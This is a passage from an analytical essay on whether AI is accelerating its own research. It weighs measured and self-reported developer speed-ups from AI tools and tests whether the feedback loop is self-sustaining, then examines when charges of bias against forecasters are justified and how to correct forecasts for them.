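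METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without it. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a task by themselves) and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

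A trial can greatly understate the speed-up from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save half an hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, cutting the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 5 percent instead of 27 percent.

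Nobody knows how far selection distorted METR's result. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20 percent. This reanalysis uses assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, so it is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as a best estimate.

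The follow-up makes it likely that AI now speeds up many developers whom it slowed down in early 2025. If so, people who say that AI makes them faster may now be right that it does but still wrong about how much. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had collected both beliefs and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people. No comparable measurement of the error exists for the tools researchers use today.

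### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate report of speed can mislead a forecaster, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. It asked how much faster AI made their work and, in three different ways, how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and from 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

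METR gives an example of how AI can increase a worker's speed by more than the value of their work. Someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of the job as before. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But without AI the person would never have built the website, and it may be worth little. The relevant figure for a model of feedback in AI research is closer to the increase in value than to the increase in speed.

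On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. The trend is plausible, but the recalled figure is close to the speed-up that developers in the 2025 trial believed they had when measurements showed they were slower. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that trial, although METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do work that suits AI less. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

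The sample may also over-represent people with strong views about AI, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which lends some support to the respondents' other answers. But the question was hypothetical, and METR had to estimate the salaries.

### From code written to software shipped

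Company records don't depend on memory, but they mostly count activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

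The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI was linked to 1.46 times as much output. Developers gained about 12 percent when they started using AI and more as they used it longer. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. However, these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

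The typical pull request became larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The load on each reviewer doubled, even though automated review took over some of the work and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence about slow damage to the code. The study did not measure the value of the additional code. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In the company's older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding about mature projects.

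In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from code changes to finished releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more commits, the small batches of changes that programmers save as they work. They also worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

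Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount, a version of the limit in Amdahl's law. The researchers expect better AI to relieve these bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, including the code that AI laboratories use for research.

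### The laboratories' own figures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several figures that AI laboratories have published about themselves. In a poll that Anthropic reported in April 2026, staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain from Claude. Anthropic also found that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people did in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

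None of these figures measures research progress. The fourfold gain is a self-report of the kind that proved wrong in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Lines of code measure activity, and in the study by Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents also raised the number of lines about eightfold but raised releases by 20 percent. OpenAI's figure shows how much more it is willing to spend on AI coding. This is some evidence that its managers find it useful, but managers can overestimate the benefit just as their staff can. The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring the ability that matters, though choosing well between options is only part of research. METR's November examination of Anthropic avoided some of these problems by measuring progress in the models themselves, though how much AI contributed to that progress remained a guess.

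### From speed-up to self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues use the reported speed-up to ask whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself. By this they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

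- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at 1 because both roughly tripled each year (efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability);
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, which nobody has measured well;
- the number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

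Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The unknown quantity, the increase in research effort per index point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes research four times as productive, productivity has risen by an average of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent, per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. Correcting for an exaggerated speed-up strengthens their conclusion, because even the exaggerated speed-up is too small to sustain the loop.

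The correction can matter more under other assumptions. By one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold each year when every stage of building a model is counted. If research effort still triples each year, the first quantity rises from 1 to about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Algorithms improve threefold a year (threshold 15%) | Algorithms improve tenfold a year (threshold 7%) |
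|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, as staff report | 9% | Not self-sustaining | Self-sustaining |
| 2 times | 4% | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |

In the last column, a forecaster who accepts the staff's figure would conclude that AI progress already sustains itself, but halving that figure reverses the conclusion. The example shows that an error as large as the one METR measured can change a forecaster's answer. It does not show whether the tenfold estimate is better than the threefold one.

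Overstated speed-ups can still give a correct estimate of feedback, or even one that is too low, because the calculation depends on how much the speed-up has grown. If people always report twice the true figure, a reported rise from 4 to 8 times is a true rise from 2 to 4, and both are doublings. If the exaggeration shrinks over time, the reports understate the growth. The developers in the 2025 trial thought that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it made them 0.84 times as fast. If they now correctly reported being 2 times as fast, their reports would show growth by a factor of 1.6, but the true factor would be about 2.4.

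The average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first ten points raised productivity to only 1.5 times its starting level, the last six must have raised it by about 18 percent each to reach 4 times, which is above even the higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, however, because a shortage of computing power or data could weaken the loop again. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers and slowly at everything else.

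Cunningham and colleagues want to replace self-reports with a randomised trial of how more capable AI affects research. A laboratory could randomly assign teams its newest model or the previous one, then compare how much each team's work improved the next model. Asking the teams to estimate the effect themselves would show whether the error found in self-reports in 2025 has persisted.

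## What a charge of bias can and cannot show

The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped up their work, although it had slowed them down. A forecaster has good reason to give less weight to beliefs like theirs, because METR measured the error. Most charges of bias in the debate about an intelligence explosion are made without such a measurement. A critic points out that someone works for an AI company, enjoys science fiction or cannot picture exponential growth, and concludes that the person's forecast is wrong.

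### Causes and content

Someone who rejects a claim because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but the structure is right, and chemists accept it because of later measurements.

The cause of a belief can still matter. Philosophers who make a "debunking argument" of the kind Guy Kahane set out in 2011 claim that some process explains why people hold a belief and would have produced it whether or not it was true, so people should give the belief up. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* illustrates this with an imaginary virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learns they have the virus should stop relying on their own conviction, but a dermatologist's data on sunlight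 and skin cancer are as good as before. The argument removes one reason for the belief but gives no reason to think sunlight is safe.

Few real influences control a belief as completely as the virus does. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* discusses everyday accusations that people believe something only because they are liberal, Christian or American, and argues that evidence of such an influence only sometimes undermines a belief. The philosopher Roger White was more doubtful about these accusations in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010). One of his examples is G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that was standard there. Cohen realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. On White's view, this should trouble Cohen mainly because able people at Harvard considered the same arguments and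 disagreed. How Cohen came to his belief adds little to that disagreement. The position is similar for a researcher at an AI company who would have expected slower progress after a career at a university, and for a professor who would have expected faster progress at a company.

A charge that bias produced a forecast matters more when readers have to trust the forecaster than when they can check the evidence themselves. Thorstad's case against an explosion uses published figures on semiconductor research, so his motives make no difference to it. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes coding about twice as fast is partly a personal judgement, and a reader who adopts it is trusting him. Many forecasts combine parts that readers can check with parts they must take on trust. Anyone can check the formula that Cunningham and colleagues used to test whether AI progress already sustains itself, but the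 fourfold gain they put into it came from Anthropic's staff. Evidence that the staff are biased is a reason to change that number but doesn't undermine the formula.

Even an argument that readers can check requires some trust, because a biased author may have looked harder for mistakes in the calculations that gave unwelcome results. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions the similar case of a lawyer who calls only helpful experts. A juror can reasonably discount their testimony even though each expert is honest. The best response for a reader of forecasts is to look for the arguments the author left out.

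### Grounds for calling someone biased

Ballantyne asks when a person may dismiss an opponent who is about equally informed and able. It is not enough to reason that one's own view is correct, that the opponent must therefore be wrong, and that only bias can explain such a mistake in a capable person. Anyone could use this reasoning against anyone, including people who know far more.

A charge of bias has a better basis when the evidence supports only one answer, as photographs from space do for the shape of the Earth. No evidence that strong exists for or against an intelligence explosion.

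Critics can also point to a factor that usually distorts judgement. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and listeners then learn that he is Aksel's father. Most would discount his opinion, but they would have less reason to if he judged such contests for a living and had trained himself not to favour his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, and argues that a critic has to search for such factors as carefully as for biasing ones. A good record on scored forecasts is another enlightening factor, so someone who suspects Ajeya Cotra of a taste for dramatic predictions should also consider that she came third in the 2025 survey of AI forecasts, and that one of her next predictions proved too cautious.

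Finally, a person may feel sure that they are unbiased and infer that their opponent must be biased. Ballantyne compares this person to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair reasoning without the pilot noticing. To trust her fuel calculations, the pilot needs an oxygen detector, because rechecking them with a brain that may be impaired would not help. In *Bias Defended*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that an unbiased person is generally better placed than a biased one to keep a view when others disagree. That seems right, but people can use this advantage only if they have some evidence, beyond their own impression, that they are unbiased.

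### The bias blind spot

People find bias in others much more easily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, without using the word "bias", and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students at a selective university might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85, although the students in a class cannot, on average, be less biased than the class average.

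In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with their peers on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves in this way. Of the 79, 24 percent accepted that they had done so, 63 percent said their ratings were accurate, and 13 percent said they had been too modest.

Pronin and colleagues also gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. Students in these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 out of 7) more than their own (3.57). When they were asked about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference between their ratings of themselves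 and their partners was too small to be reliable.

*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of these studies in Hong Kong and the United States. Among 969 participants, the gap between people's ratings of their own bias and of other people's was 1.00 on a standardised scale, about as large as the 0.86 in the original. In the largest sample, only 18 percent admitted that they had flattered themselves.

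The two studies differed on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy. The original study found no blind spot for these, perhaps because a missed deadline is hard to overlook, but Chandrashekar and colleagues found a small one (0.34) for the three together. Forecasters may therefore admit more readily that their plans run late than that they favour evidence for their own views, but they probably still think other people's plans are worse.

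*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main causes of the blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. Ballantyne cites an experiment in which American and Canadian students judged the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Those who disagreed with the decision attributed more self-interest to him than those who agreed did. When two people look at the same chart of AI progress and disagree about what comes next, each is likely to attribute the other's view to bias.

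### Uneven scrutiny by informed people

Knowing more about a subject does not reliably protect people from favouring their own side. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to rate arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more time on opposing arguments, largely to find fault with them. In another task, they chose which arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each one, and they preferred sources that agreed with them. These effects were stronger among students who knew more about politics or held firmer views.

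In 2009, Taber and two colleagues found the same uneven scrutiny on eight issues. Taber and Lodge had also reported that reading balanced arguments made opinions more extreme, but this finding has held up less well. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and found that people generally moved towards the evidence they read, even when it contradicted their views.

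It can also be reasonable to scrutinize opposing arguments more closely than supporting ones. An astronomer should check a report that a planet has left its orbit more carefully than a report that it has not. Closer scrutiny is biased when it protects a view more than the evidence for that view justifies, which is hard to judge when people disagree about how strong the evidence is.

In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi observes that political knowledge seems to make biased reasoning worse, and identifies conditions that give reason to doubt a belief. Two of these conditions are that being wrong has almost no consequences for the individual and that other people scrutinise the individual's beliefs. A public statement that an intelligence explosion will or will not happen by 2060 fits both. A forecast for next year in a tournament with prizes fits the first much less well, which is one reason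 to give it more weight.

### Yudkowsky's catalogue and his warnings

In the 2008 book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky describes about ten kinds of error that could affect how people judge threats to humanity. The table applies some of them to forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

| Finding in the chapter | Possible effect on a forecast |
|---|---|
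| People living on flood plains treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible | Too low, because no explosion has ever happened |
| Added detail makes a story more convincing | Too high after a detailed scenario, too low after a detailed reassurance |
| News reports about AI mention the *Terminator* films as if they were earlier cases | Closer to the film's plot, whether or not that is likely |
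| People in a group stay calm in an emergency because the others look calm | Too low |
| When people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, 43 percent of the answers fell outside | Too narrow a range of dates, in either direction |

With a list this long, a critic can find a bias to match any forecast. Yudkowsky warns in the chapter that every true but uncomfortable idea will resemble at least one known error. He advises critics to look for factual mistakes first, and asks why the psychology should matter if there are none. He gives the example of the journalist Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a gradual rise in machine ability a more mature scenario than a sudden one. Yudkowsky replied that how fast ability would rise was a technical question and that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". The same reply applies to anyone who cites other people's biases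 as evidence that the rise will be sudden.

He applied the lesson to himself too. He had once given a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, and in the chapter he called this forecast "complete gibberish".

Yudkowsky had given a more personal version of the warning in a 2007 essay, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He recalled telling his mother that experts who claim to be 99 percent sure are right only about 70 percent of the time. He added that she should apply this to herself too, but she was delighted and said she would use it all the time. Drawing on Taber and Lodge's research, he argues that learning about biases gives people more ways to reject unwelcome arguments, and that someone who uses them selectively will change their mind more slowly than before.

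### How to correct a forecast for bias

A charge of bias becomes useful when it tells a reader how far to move a forecast, and in which direction. That takes five steps:

1. Name the bias and the standard against which it is an error.
2. Show that people like this forecaster have it on questions like this one.
3. Estimate its direction and size.
4. Find out whether the forecaster has already allowed for it.
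5. Adjust the forecast by whatever error remains.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2029. She has made 90 earlier forecasts of 20 percent about AI, and 10 of those events, or 11 percent, happened. A well-calibrated forecaster would see 10 or fewer happen only about 2 percent of the time, so she probably gives this kind of event too high a probability. If she had made only nine such forecasts and one had come true, the same rate would be almost no evidence of bias, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see one or none come true 44 percent of the time.

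The correction is easiest to make in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Her forecast of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, and her record of 10 successes and 80 failures is odds of 1 to 8. Halving the odds of the new forecast lowers it from 20 to 11 percent. If her record had shown the opposite error, doubling the odds to 1 to 2 would have raised the forecast to 33 percent. This correction assumes that the earlier events were similar to the new one. If they were all test scores, her record is weaker evidence about when AI will take over research.

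Critics often know that a forecaster is probably biased but not in which direction. A bias of unknown direction barely changes the forecast unless the bias is very large. Suppose the forecast is 20 percent, and halving and doubling the odds are equally likely to be right. The best estimate is then the average of 11 and 33 percent, which is 22 percent. If there is instead a three-quarters chance that the odds should be halved and a one-quarter chance that they should be doubled, the estimate falls to about 17 percent. If the odds are equally likely to be five times too high or five times too low, the corrected forecasts are 5 and 56 percent, and their average is 30 percent.

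### The procedure applied to both arguments

Supporters of the underestimation argument can easily name a bias, since many experiments have shown exponential growth bias. Their argument is weakest in showing that this bias affects AI forecasts. The experiments were not about AI, and AI researchers can calculate growth instead of guessing it.

Experts' forecasts of test scores were mostly too low, but we can't tell why from that record alone. We also can't assume the bias is as large as it was in the laboratory, where its size depended heavily on how fast the quantity grew and how the question described the growth. A reader who doesn't know the cause could still raise new forecasts of test scores by the amount that similar forecasts fell short in the past. Nobody can do that for the probability of an intelligence explosion, because no such forecast has reached its target date.

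In at least one case, the biased-forecaster argument has better evidence on the direction and size of the error. Progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and a critic can cite that measured error whether or not the planning fallacy caused it.

This argument is weakest on whether the forecasters have already allowed for the error. The forecast in *AI 2027* has already been adjusted by the 65 percent figure, which moved superintelligence to mid-2029, 51 months after publication. A critic who slows progress to 65 percent again corrects twice for the same error and gets 78 months, or October 2031.

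But a forecaster who knows about a bias may still have it. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic experiment, most students expected others to underestimate fast growth and still underestimated it themselves. According to Ballantyne, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke think people fail to correct their judgements because they are unaware of their mental processes, cannot control them, have wrong theories about what biases them, or lack the motivation. They are pessimistic even about trained psychologists. Arguing against one's own first judgement can help, but people who struggle to think of counterarguments may become more confident in it.

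The best evidence of a correction is a forecaster's original figure published beside the adjusted one, as *AI 2027* did with its dates. When forecasters say only that they have considered their biases, a reader has to guess how much they changed the forecast. Suppose the forecaster in the 20 percent example is equally likely to have already made the full correction or none. The reader should then lower the forecast to about 16 percent, the average of 20 and 11.
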